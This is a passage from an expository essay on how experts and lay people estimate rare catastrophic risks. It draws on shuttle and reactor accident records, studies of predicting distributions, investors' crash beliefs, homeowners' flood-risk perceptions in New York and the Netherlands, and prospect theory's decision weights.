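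Weather forecasters, who get quick feedback, are well calibrated, and so are some other experts. Hammitt and Shlyakhter also cite doctors, who are reasonably well calibrated on patients' chances of survival. Industrial hygienists, who assess workplace dangers, estimated the 90th percentile of chemical workers' exposure fairly accurately, though they put the median much too high. Bailey found that when six of the most experienced national laboratories compared physical standards such as length and mass, the errors came close to a bell curve. These tests cover fairly common outcomes, and checking forecasts of much rarer ones could take lifetimes.

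### Shuttle losses and reactor accidents

Engineers have sometimes estimated the probability of disasters that later happened. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke up on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th.

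| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of no loss in the first 24 flights | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% | 1 in 1.1 million |

The first 24 flights gave almost no evidence about which estimate was right, because both made a clean record likely. The loss on the 25th nearly settled the question in the engineers' favor. The chance of at least one loss by then was 22% on their figure and 1 in 4,000 on the managers'. A single failure can therefore discredit a tiny probability estimate that a short run of successes could not confirm.

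Two losses are too few to measure the shuttle's risk precisely. They fit any constant risk between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19 per flight (the 95% confidence interval), and the risk wasn't constant, because NASA changed the shuttle after each accident. The engineers were experts too, so their success supports asking the people who work on the hardware and is no evidence for the public's judgement.

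The record of nuclear reactors is harder to interpret. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a total of roughly 15,000 years, so the expected number of meltdowns at that rate was 0.75. There had been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the study's estimate were right, the chance of three or more would be about 4%, so the estimate looks too low, but the record doesn't rule it out.

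The answer depends on what one counts. The three accidents destroyed five reactor cores, and at the study's calculated rate, the chance of five or more independent meltdowns is about 1 in 900. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they weren't independent. The study was about American reactors, which had run for nearly 4,000 years in total and had one meltdown. At the same rate, the chance of at least one was a little under one in five. The American record is therefore consistent with the study's estimate, but the worldwide record suggests that the estimate didn't apply to reactors of other designs and in other places.

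Designers now often claim that newer reactors have a meltdown risk of 1 in 100,000 per year or lower. At 1 in 100,000, 400 such reactors would have a meltdown about every 250 years, so decades of safe operation could not confirm the claim. Counts of meltdowns also do not show whether experts can predict death tolls.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Records are no help with a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts then have to rely on calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very small calculated probability can't be taken at face value, because the chance of a mistake in the argument may be far larger. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

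P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that probability is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The sound case then contributes just under 1 in a billion to the risk, and the flawed case contributes 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

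Taleb's argument covers only uncertainty about a model's parameters, whereas Ord and colleagues also allow for a wrong theory, a wrong model or an arithmetic error. Such errors are common. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. One estimate from a statistical model is that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues therefore regard a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw as optimistic.

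The weakest part of the calculation is the risk if the argument is flawed, because there are no statistics for it. That risk could still be low, since a flawed proof of safety doesn't make something dangerous. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be only about 2 in a billion. The formula shows that the reported figure deserves little trust, but calculating a better one requires guessing the risk if the argument is flawed.

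Ord and colleagues accept that a mistake could just as easily make a calculated risk too high as too low for ordinary probabilities, but they argue that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. They also point out that a second, independent argument can help a great deal. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The second argument adds much less when both rest on the same theory, as safety arguments often do.

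The formula also works with less extreme numbers, such as the shuttle managers' figure. An outsider might have estimated a 1 in 10 chance that the managers' reasoning was wrong and, if it was, a 1 in 100 chance of losing the shuttle on each flight. That makes the overall risk about 1 in 1,000 per flight, a hundred times what the managers claimed. The outsider could have made this estimate without knowing any engineering, though it would still have been several times lower than the engineers' estimate.

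This gives lay people good reason to distrust an expert who calls a catastrophe a one-in-a-billion event, but it doesn't justify whatever number they prefer. An estimate of 1 in 100 for the risk in the first example would be ten thousand times the corrected figure.

### Would lay people have done better?

Lay people's ranges are also too narrow, and Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe the tendency as well documented among both experts and lay people. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes a 1969 study by Howard Raiffa and Marc Alpert in which twice as many true values fell outside people's 50% ranges as inside, when the numbers should have been equal. Ben-David and colleagues found that their executives did about as badly as the participants in earlier experiments, who were mostly students.

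These similar scores don't show that the groups are equally good, because the students and the executives answered different questions, and anyone will miss more often on harder or more misleading ones. Experts may also give ranges that are narrower but much closer to the truth. If the true value is 112, an expert who says 90 to 110 and a lay person who says 500 to 600 have both missed, but only the expert's answer is useful.

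When researchers ask for ranges, lay people leave too little room for surprises, as experts do. This counts against one simple argument for the public's judgment, that lay people err on the safe side while experts err in the opposite direction. Lay people do overestimate deaths from rare causes, but at least part of the contrast with experts may come from the form of the question.

To compare experts and lay people fairly, researchers would have to ask both groups to estimate a range for the same quantity at the same time, as some did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They would also have to record how far each answer was from the truth.

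## Whether people know the shape of distributions

Lay people and experts both give ranges that are too narrow, but people can know a lot about a distribution without being able to state a range. People who have never heard of a power law expect some films to earn a hundred times as much as others, and don't expect anyone to live for 700 years. If they have the same sense of how disasters vary, Taleb is right that the public understands something about tails that surveys of death tolls don't measure.

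### Predicting a total from the value so far

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) tested whether people know the shape of distributions by asking 350 undergraduates to predict totals from partial amounts. For example, they asked how much a film would take in total if it had taken $10 million so far, and how long a poem was if a friend read out line 5.

The best answer combines the value so far with knowledge of how such quantities usually turn out. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for combining the two, gives

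P(total | value so far) ∝ P(value so far | total) × P(total)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the distribution of totals, such as the takings of all films. For the term before it, the researchers assumed that people are equally likely to come across a film or a life at any point in its course, which makes the term 1/total. They took the best guess to be the median of the result, the figure that the true total is as likely to exceed as to fall short of.

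Life spans roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The best guess for the life span of a man of 18, 39 or 51 is therefore about 75, because his age is little help in predicting when he will die. A man who has reached 75 can expect to live several more years, and a man of 96 very few.

Film takings roughly follow a power law, which has no typical size to return to. If α is the tail exponent, then

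P(total > x | value so far) = (value so far / x)^(α + 1)

Setting this chance to one half gives

best guess = value so far × 2^(1/(α + 1))

The multiplier is the same for every film. For the curve that best fitted real takings, it was about 1.5, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.7. A film that has taken $6 million should end up with about $9 million, and one that has taken $40 million with about $60 million. The same rule would give absurd predictions for life spans, such as a 10-year-old dying at 15 and a 75-year-old living to 112.

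| Shape of the distribution | Examples | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Life spans, film running times | Near the average, or a little above the value so far once that passes the average |
| Power law | Film takings, poem lengths | The value so far times a constant |
| Erlang (one hump, with a tail that falls away exponentially) | Terms in the US House of Representatives, pharaohs' reigns | The value so far plus a constant |

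Someone who ignored these differences and used one rule for every quantity would be badly wrong about at least some of them. The simplest such rule is to double whatever you are told.

### Which quantities people got right

The students' median answers matched the best predictions for life spans, film running times, film takings, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives. They predicted a multiple of the figure they were given or a value near the average, depending on which suited the quantity. They were also close on cake baking times, which follow no simple curve.

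The students did worse at predicting how long pharaohs would reign. The best prediction adds about 6.5 years to the time a pharaoh has already ruled, but the students' answers were higher. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years. Someone who believed that should add about 12 years, and the first group's predictions were close to this. So the students had the shape of the distribution right but overestimated the typical reign. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students reasoned from modern monarchs and didn't adjust enough for shorter lives in ancient Egypt.

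Two other questions gave less clear results. Just over half of the students said marriages last "forever", which made medians useless, so the researchers dropped that question. Specialists disagreed about the true distribution of time spent on hold with a box office. The students' answers to that question fitted a power law with a tail exponent of about 1.4, meaning they added roughly a third to the time already spent waiting.

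This is the best evidence that lay people distinguish thin tails from fat ones. The students' predictions fit the distribution of film takings, which has an exponent below 1 and is therefore nearly as fat-tailed as that of the war deaths Clauset and colleagues studied.

### A crowd whose members each know two cases

Each student made only one prediction about each quantity, so the match was between the group's medians and the best predictions. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a reply subtitled *The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, argued that a group can look well informed even when each member knows very little. In their model, a person remembers a few cases and answers with the smallest one that exceeds the value given. If a new film has taken $40 million so far, someone who remembers films that took $55 million and $300 million will say $55 million, while someone who remembers $20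 million and $300 million will say $300 million. Each guess is crude, but people remember different films, so the median of many guesses follows the real distribution.

They found that two remembered cases per person were enough to reproduce the group's accuracy. The spread of the students' answers also fitted this account better than the idea that everyone knew almost the whole distribution.

In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) repeatedly used each person's answers to generate that person's later questions, so that the results would come to reflect what the individual believed. The results didn't fit the idea that people remember only a few cases, and the researchers concluded that individuals know a fair amount about everyday distributions.

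Judgments of tail risk depend heavily on how many cases each person remembers. If one case in a hundred is extreme, only about 2% of people who remember two cases will remember an extreme one. A minority that small has almost no effect on the group's median estimate, even if they are the only ones who know how bad things can get.

### Drawing a distribution instead of describing it

In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) showed everyone the data instead of relying on what people happened to remember. They recruited 619 adults online and asked them to imagine a large bag of ping-pong balls, each numbered from 1 to 10. Participants then saw 100 of the numbers, each for 0.6 seconds. Some saw mostly low numbers, some mostly high numbers, some mostly middle numbers, and some an even spread.

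The researchers then asked participants to predict the values of another hundred balls from the same bag. One group answered by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns on screen. A second group imagined the balls lined up from smallest to largest and stated the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th. Other groups stated an average, or limits they were 90% certain a single ball's value would not pass.

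| | Drew the distribution | Stated the seven values |
|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Answers wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Average error | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Rise in the answer when the true value rose by 1 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Share of balls inside the average 80% range | 82% | 48% |

Drawing helped most at the top of the distribution. People who stated their estimates had four times the error of people who drew for the largest ball, and twice the error for the smallest. Asking directly for limits worked somewhat better than asking for the seven values, but the resulting 80% ranges held only 65% of the balls, even after the researchers removed illogical answers.

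So the overconfidence that appears when people state ranges can come partly from the question. The same may be true of the flattened line in the Oregon surveys, because people who stated values raised their answers only about half as much as they should have, while people who drew them hardly flattened the line. But the task of stating values was confusing. About 60% of the people who did it gave values out of order, such as a 75th ball smaller than the 50th. Among the rest, the average error was only 26% larger than among the people who drew.

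*Lay Understanding of Illness Probability Distributions* used a similar method to study knowledge people already have. Participants produced whole distributions for how long illnesses last, and could be accurate about both the average and the shape.

Other evidence suggests that people expect fat tails even when the true distribution has thin ones. In *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events*, Urminsky asked people about outcomes such as the number of heads in ten coin flips. The chance of nine or more heads is about 1%, which can be calculated from the rules. People gave the extreme results too much probability and the moderately unusual ones too little. Experts were more accurate than novices but made the same kind of error.

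This weakens the case that people can tell which distributions have heavy tails. Someone who overestimates the extremes of every distribution will seem to judge wars and epidemics well and coin flips badly, even if they see no difference between them. The predictions about films and life spans are better evidence because they differed in the way the actual distributions do.

People pay attention to tails that someone describes to them. In *Chasing Tails*, Kagan, Hyndman and Davis (2026) paid people to choose between uncertain waits and made them sit through one of the waits they chose. When two waits had the same average and variance, people preferred a small chance of each of many long delays to a larger chance of one particular long delay. Their choices fitted a model in which people judge a wait by its expected shortfall, the average of its worst cases. When they could learn about only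 part of a distribution, most wanted to know about the longest waits. These experiments show that people care about the tail and weigh it in roughly the way Taleb recommends. They don't show whether people can judge a tail that nobody has described. The waits also lasted minutes, and many had a known maximum.

### Investors' beliefs about a crash

Share price movements have a fat tail, so they can be used to test whether people know the shape of a real distribution. Since 1989, the economist Robert Shiller has asked American investors for the probability, from 0 to 100%, of a catastrophic stock-market crash within six months, "like that of October 28, 1929 or October 19, 1987". The market fell by 12.8% on the first date and by 22.6% on the second. The respondents include wealthy individuals and professionals who invest for institutions.

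*Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (Kim, 2016) reports that investors surveyed from 1989 to 2015 put the probability of a crash within six months at 19% on average, with a median of 10%. Crashes of the size they were asked about happened at a rate of 1.7% per six months from 1929 to 1988.

That historical rate comes from just two crashes in 59 years. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 6% per six months, so the true rate may well be higher than 1.7%. But even 6% is below the median answer. An investor who answered 10% every six months from 1989 to 2015 would have expected about five crashes, and one who answered 19% would have expected ten, but none occurred. If the chance had been 10% each time, the probability of no crashes over that period would have been about 1 in 300. The next qualifying crash was on 16 March 2020, when the Dow Jones index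 fell by 12.9%.

Investors may have been thinking of a slower fall than a one-day collapse, such as the fall in share prices in 2008. *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2024) compares their answers with the chance of a 15% fall over six months (one passage gives the threshold as 20%). That chance was about 6%, both in the long historical record and, on average, in option prices. By this measure, the mean answer was still three times too high, but the median was less than twice the true figure. If investors did mean a slower fall, the typical investor was therefore not wildly wrong, and much of the exaggeration came from a minority who gave very high answers.

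The researchers also tried different wordings on 500 people recruited online. Removing the word "catastrophic", or replacing the two famous dates with "of 20%", changed the average answer by at most about one percentage point.

Taleb's argument about size can't justify the mean answer either. An elevenfold overestimate of the probability would be a correct judgement of expected loss only if the average crash were eleven times as large as the 12.8% threshold, and a market can't lose more than 100% of its value. Even for the median answer to be correct in this sense, the average one-day loss would have to be about 75%, while the two crashes in the question averaged 18%.

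Investors did know some things about crashes. Share prices move by about 1% on a typical day, so someone who believed that these moves followed a bell curve would say that a fall of 12.8% was practically impossible. Almost nobody who gives such a fall a 10% chance can believe that. The yearly averages of investors' answers also correlated at between 0.43 and 0.57 with signs of danger in the market, such as the volatility of share prices. The answers therefore had some resolution, although they were too high overall.

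In most years individual investors gave higher probabilities than institutional ones, but the professionals' answers were also far above the historical rate. The individuals were more easily swayed by things that had nothing to do with shares. Their answers were 2.1 percentage points higher if they lived within 30 miles of a recent moderate earthquake, strong enough to feel but too weak to do much damage, and 2.5 points lower if they lived near a shop that had just sold a winning lottery ticket. Effects of this size explain only a small part of the exaggeration, and Goetzmann and colleagues found neither among the institutional investors. Professional experience seems to protect people from some irrelevant influences without making them well calibrated.

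### Option prices as a benchmark

Option prices are useful because they give a new estimate every day and people who trade on a bad estimate lose money. But they don't measure probabilities directly. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the market crashes, and the chance of a crash is 2%. The contract pays out $2 on average, but investors may pay $4 for it because the money would arrive just when their other investments had collapsed. Anyone who read the price as a probability would put the chance of a crash at 4%.

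The extra $2 is a premium for bearing risk, like the amount by which a house insurance premium exceeds the average claim. It tends to grow when investors are frightened, so a rise in option prices can mean that a crash has become more likely, that people have become less willing to bear the risk of one, or both. Kim gives this as a reason to ask investors what they believe instead of inferring it from prices.

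Goetzmann and colleagues used a method by the economist Ian Martin that adjusts for the premium by assuming a particular attitude to risk. If real investors fear losses more than the assumed investor does, some of the premium stays in the estimate. The estimated probability would then be too high, and the survey answers would be even further from the truth than they look. The 6.2% average agrees with the historical frequency of such falls, which gives some support to the average but not to the estimate for any particular day.

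The premium also suggests that investors' stated probabilities in the survey, like prices, may combine how likely a crash is with how much people would mind one, as Taleb would expect. But an investor who took such a probability literally might stay out of the market for decades.

### From ordinary values to unseen extremes

The students who predicted film takings so well were never asked about a film that had taken more than $100 million. Their answers are also weak evidence of what they know about the tail, because the best guess hardly depends on its shape. The next table shows the formula's best guess for a film that has taken $40 million, for three different tail exponents.

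| Tail exponent | Best guess (median) | Average total | Chance of passing $400 million | Chance of passing $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $60 million | $97 million | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1.4 | $53 million | $69 million | 1 in 250 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 2 | $50 million | $60 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Between the first row and the last, the best guess falls by a sixth, while the chance of passing $4 billion falls by a factor of 400. About 35 students answered for each starting value, and the median answer of a group that size could easily be $50 million or $60 million by chance. The students could therefore have been nearly perfect at the task and still wrong by a factor of hundreds about the chance of the greatest successes. They could also have been wrong about expected takings, since the average depends on the tail much more than the median does.

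The ping-pong ball experiment has a different limitation, in that no ball could exceed 10 and people had already seen every value they needed to draw. With a real hazard, there is an even chance that the next hundred events will include one larger than any in the last hundred. For a quantity distributed like height, the new record will hardly differ from the old one. For one that follows the "80/20" power law, each event that breaks the record has a 45% chance of being more than twice as large as the old record. Someone who would do well in the experiment by drawing exactly what they had seen would therefore judge such a hazard badly.

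People's predictions of how long pharaohs reigned suggest that, when they judge extremes they have never experienced, they borrow the shape of the distribution from something familiar. This works when the two things are alike. Someone who thinks of a new virus as another seasonal flu will expect a death toll within the usual range, while someone who thinks of the Black Death will expect a catastrophe, and neither needs to know anything about the virus. The disaster multipliers people gave for nuclear power, which they may have borrowed from nuclear weapons, had the right general form but were probably much too large.

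Lay people therefore seem to know which everyday quantities vary enormously, and they can express this well when researchers let them predict or draw. This supports Taleb against the view that the public has no sense of distributions, but it is knowledge of the body of the distribution, where people have plenty of experience. Researchers could check beliefs about the tail itself in the case of market crashes. Investors knew that extreme falls happen but put their probability several times too high, while the finance executives gave ranges for yearly returns that left far too little room for bad years. Which error people make seems to depend on how researchers ask the question, which suggests that people don't have a clear idea of the tail.

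## Judged probability and damage of floods, and what people do about them

Researchers can use floods to test Taleb's suspicion that people build the size of a disaster into their estimates of its probability, because homeowners can separately estimate how often water will reach the house and what the repairs would cost. If he is right, multiplying the two estimates should give roughly the right expected loss.

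### New York after Hurricane Sandy

Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015), in *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, asked homeowners in New York City both questions. Hurricane Sandy had flooded parts of the city in October 2012, killing 43 people there and causing about $19 billion of damage. In March and April 2013, interviewers telephoned people who owned houses in flood-prone areas, and 1,035 completed the survey.

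For comparison, the researchers used a computer model that simulates 549 storms to calculate how often and how deeply each city block floods. They then estimated the cost of repairing each respondent's house from standard curves that relate water depth to damage.

The interviewers told all respondents that, according to experts, the city's official high-risk areas flood once in 100 years on average. They asked whether a flood at the respondent's own home would happen more often, less often or about as often as that. They then narrowed the range with a follow-up question and asked for a best estimate in years. Later, they asked what it would cost to repair the home and its contents after a flood. An answer counts as correct in the table if it was within 50% of the model's figure.

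| | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of a flood | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Damage if a flood comes | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Probability × damage | 35% | 18% | 48% |

Fewer people were right about the expected loss than about either the probability or the damage of a flood, because their errors on the two did not cancel out. More people overestimated the expected loss than underestimated it.

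The scoring counts overestimates more readily than underestimates. An answer counted as too high if it was more than one and a half times the model's figure, but as too low only if it was less than half that figure. This difference can't explain the result for probability, because 51% of answers were still too high when the researchers widened the margin to 75%. About a quarter of all respondents expected a flood more often than once in 10 years, and no respondent's risk was that high in the model.

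The underestimates of damage were milder. With the 75% margin, 63% of people were right about damage, 20% were too low and 17% were too high. The typical New Yorker expected repairs to cost less than the model's estimate, but usually not far less.

### Why the average looked accurate

On average, respondents said that a flood would reach their home once in 72 years. The model's average for the same homes was about once in 50 years. The similarity may not mean that the group was well informed, because the two figures seem to be different kinds of average. The 72 appears to be the mean of the years people stated, while the 50 is a mean probability of 2% a year converted into years.

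Four invented homeowners show how much this matters. Each has a true risk of 2% a year.

| Stated answer | Yearly probability it implies | Verdict with a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5 years | 20% | Too high |
| Once in 10 years | 10% | Too high |
| Once in 73 years | 1.4% | Correct |
| Once in 200 years | 0.5% | Too low |

Their answers average 72 years, as in the survey, and the shares who are too high, correct and too low almost match the survey's. But their probabilities average 8%, or about once in 12 years, which is four times the true risk. One answer of 200 years raises the mean number of years a lot but hardly changes the mean probability.

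The answers also had little connection with where people lived. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes maps that divide the city into zones by flood risk.

| FEMA zone | Yearly probability on FEMA's map | Average in the storm model | Residents expecting a flood more often than once in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-100 zone | 1% or more | 2.7% | 46% |
| 1-in-500 zone | 0.2% | 1.6% | 44% |
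| X zone | Below 0.2% | 0.08% | 49% |

In the model, homes in the first zone flood about 33 times as often as homes in the last, yet owners in the two zones gave nearly the same answers. Across all respondents, when the model's probability was ten times higher, the stated probability was only about 30% higher. People distinguished levels of damage somewhat better. When the model's repair bill was ten times higher, the stated repair bill was roughly twice as high.

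### The Dutch river delta

Mol, Botzen and colleagues (2020), in *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, asked similar questions in a place without a recent disaster. In 2018 they surveyed homeowners behind the dikes of the Rhine and the Meuse, and analysed 1,848 responses. Only 6% had ever had flood damage, although 63% remembered exceptionally high river levels nearby. The researchers gave respondents no expert figure as a starting point. Respondents could enter any return period, with a logarithmic scale to help them, or tick a box marked "never".

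Dutch law required the dikes to withstand a flood expected once in 1,250 years in most of these areas, and once in 2,000 years in the rest. Most respondents overestimated the probability relative to these standards. About 10% expected a flood at least once every 10 years, although the dikes had held even in the severe river floods of 1993 and 1995. But 28% said a flood would never happen. Very few answers lay between "never" and once in 100 years, so almost no respondent's answer would be close to the average.

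Most people underestimated how deep the water would be in their home, even with a 75% margin of error. They did better on damage, where most answers were correct and at most 34% were too low. Mol and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the value of a house limits the damage, so anyone who guesses a moderate fraction of that value has a good chance of being right.

The result for depth may exaggerate people's error, because the survey asked how high they thought the water would rise and the researchers compared the answers with the maximum depth in official scenarios. The researchers defend this comparison by pointing out that Dutch dikes usually either hold or fail catastrophically, so few floods would be shallow.

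A recent disaster can't be the only reason people overestimate the chance of a flood, since the Dutch overestimated it without one. Another likely reason is that when the true chance is 1 in 1,250, guesses can be too high by far more than they can be too low, as with deaths from very rare causes.

### Whether severity raised the stated probabilities

The New York results count against Taleb's conjecture, but not decisively, because the question about probability came before the one about damage. Respondents didn't know they would later be asked how bad a flood would be, so some may have expressed its severity in their answer about probability.

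If people judge floods to be more likely when the damage would be greater, those whose homes could flood more deeply should give higher probabilities. In New York, among homes with the same modeled flood risk, owners whose homes could flood twice as deep instead gave probabilities about 20% lower. In the Netherlands, people in areas that could flood more deeply did give higher probabilities, although the legal standard for flood protection was nearly the same for everyone. That fits Taleb's conjecture, but low-lying land may also be more likely to flood in ways the standard doesn't cover. A more direct test would compare each person's stated probability with the damage that person expected.

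Worry was more clearly linked to people's estimates. New Yorkers who strongly agreed that they were worried about flooding gave probabilities about 50% higher than those who weren't worried, and they also expected more damage. People may have given high estimates because they were worried, or worried because they thought a flood was likely, and a single survey isn't enough to tell which.

Taleb's ratio α/(α − 1) is also less relevant to a single house than to an epidemic or a war, because the loss can't exceed the value of the house and its contents. The total damage to a city may be fat-tailed, but neither survey covered that. People who are badly wrong about flooding in their own homes could still judge well how much damage a great storm can do to New York.

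### How far to trust the benchmarks

Both studies count a homeowner's disagreement with official or expert figures as an error, but the experts also disagreed with one another. In New York's 1-in-500 zone, the storm model put the average risk nearly eight times higher than FEMA's map did, so a homeowner there who said "once in 64 years" agreed with the model but was far from the map's figure. Botzen and colleagues scored answers against their model because people's stated probabilities were weakly related to its estimates and not related to FEMA's zones. That doesn't show which source is more accurate, but they also note that FEMA's maps were outdated and that the agency was revising them at the time. They treat a 50% error as within the model's uncertainty, so the 50% margin is a fairer test than the 25% one.

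The Dutch benchmark is a legal standard for dikes, not a measured frequency of floods. A dike can fail in a smaller flood than the law requires it to withstand, or survive a larger one. Respondents who estimated one flood in 500 years may therefore have been more accurate than their scores indicate, though this can't be true of those who estimated one in 10 years.

Sandy makes the New York answers especially hard to interpret. About 70% of respondents had suffered flood damage from it, and 62% said it had made them see the risk as higher. A person with no other information might reasonably learn from a flood. But if the true risk were 2% a year, only about a third of people who had lived in their homes for 20 years would normally have experienced one. The survey took place just after a year in which most people in these neighbourhoods had been flooded, so homeowners who relied on their own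 experience would overestimate the risk even if they reasoned well.

Damage estimates from people who had never had flood damage followed the model's repair costs about twice as closely as estimates from people who had. Those with experience seem to have relied on what their last flood cost, which may not be a good guide to the cost of the next one.

### Beliefs and decision weights

Even a perfect estimate of a risk doesn't determine what someone will do about it. In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, the economist Nicholas Barberis (2013) says that a person first judges how likely an event is, then decides how much that possibility should influence a choice. The judgment is a belief and can be wrong, but the decision also depends on preferences, and Barberis thinks it less clear that giving a rare event extra influence at that stage is a mistake.

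Prospect theory describes the second step. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, people replace a probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They estimated γ for losses at 0.69, which gives a loss with a 2% chance a weight of about 6% and one with a 90% chance a weight of about 77%. A homeowner may correctly believe that she has a 2% chance each year of $100,000 in flood damage, an expected loss of $2,000. If she uses the weight of 6% and values money in proportion to its amount, she will pay up to about $6,000 a year for full insurance. An economist who saw only her choice might conclude that she had overestimated the risk threefold.

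This kind of weighting explains a pair of choices that Barberis describes. People typically prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $5,000 to a certain $5, but would also rather pay $5 than face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000. He adds that the two steps can reinforce each other. People may first judge the probability of an event to be 0.002 when it is 0.001, and then give it an even larger weight.

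Choices outside the laboratory rarely show whether people are acting on their beliefs about the odds or on their preferences. Many people buy home insurance with a low deductible, which means they pay less of any claim themselves. They may overestimate the chance of making a claim, or they may know the chance and dislike the thought of paying. Barberis cites indirect evidence for preferences from a study of American investors, which found that people in Catholic regions were more drawn to lottery-like shares than people in Protestant regions. Catholic teaching is more tolerant of gambling, so the difference may reflect how free people feel to enjoy a gamble rather than their beliefs about the odds.

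### Learning about a rare loss from experience

Prospect theory grew out of experiments in which people read the odds before choosing. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared this with a situation closer to living beside a river, where people learn about the risk from experience. They had 100 Israeli students choose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of money. Half read the outcomes and probabilities. The rest saw two unlabelled buttons and clicked them to sample each gamble's results, as many times as they liked, before choosing one to play for real.

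| Choice (in points) | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 3 for sure, or a 10% chance of gaining 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Lose 3 for sure, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Gain 3 for sure, or an 80% chance of gaining 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Lose 3 for sure, or an 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |

The second row is like an insurance decision, with the sure loss of 3 points as the premium. Most people who read the odds paid it, and most people who learned by sampling did not. In all four rows, the samplers chose as if they gave the rarer outcome less weight than its probability deserved. (In the last two rows, the rarer outcome is the 20% chance of getting nothing.)

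Small samples explain much of this. The typical student took only 15 samples in total from the two buttons. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 people each drew 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a rare result, 285 would see that result twice, which is the expected number. Another 323 would see it more often, but 392 would see it once or not at all, so more people would underestimate its chance than overestimate it.

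The imbalance is greater for floods because a lifetime in one house is a small sample. The next table applies the same calculation to 1,000 people who have each lived 20 years in a home with a 2% yearly flood risk.

| Floods in 20 years | People | Rate suggested by their own record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 668 | Never |
| One | 272 | Once in 20 years |
| Two or more | 60 | Once in 10 years or more often |

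From experience alone, two thirds of people have no reason to expect a flood, and the rest have reason to expect floods at least two and a half times as often as the true rate of once in 50 years. The average over all 1,000 people is still correct if their homes flood independently. But one storm floods thousands of homes at once, so whole neighbourhoods tend to be wrong in the same direction. This would make people complacent before Sandy and lead them to overestimate the risk after it, even if they interpreted the evidence they had correctly.

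In the experiment's insurance-like choice, 12 of the 25 samplers saw the large loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the other 13, who saw it at least as often as expected, only 6 took it. The difference is large, though both groups are tiny.

People may also pay most attention to what happened recently. The results from the second half of the samplers' clicks predicted 75% of their decisions, compared with 59% for the first half. Because a rare event probably didn't happen recently, this habit would reduce its influence even on someone who has seen it and remembers how often it occurred.

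### The dispute over small samples

If unrepresentative samples cause the whole difference, people who learn from experience may be deciding about a different gamble from the one the experimenter intended, rather than psychologically underweighting rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute this objection to Fox and Hadar, who raised it in 2006. Hertwig and colleagues had taken the opposite view and called for a separate theory of choices based on experience.

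The largest review of the evidence, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Choices after reading and after sampling differed by an average of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure, compared with an average of 36 points in the original experiment. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of the trials where people decided when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome. But a gap remained in cases with almost no sampling error, so something else must contribute.

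The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and much smaller when both were risky. Buying full insurance means accepting a certain cost to avoid a risk, so it is the kind of choice where experience makes the most difference. In these choices, the gap was larger for rarer outcomes, though the experiments didn't include any as rare as a Dutch flood.

Which flood policy would help depends on why homeowners underweight floods. If they have just seen too few floods, learning the statistics could correct the error. If they would underweight floods even after seeing a representative record, accurate statistics may not be enough.

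### Overestimating a loss and still taking the risk

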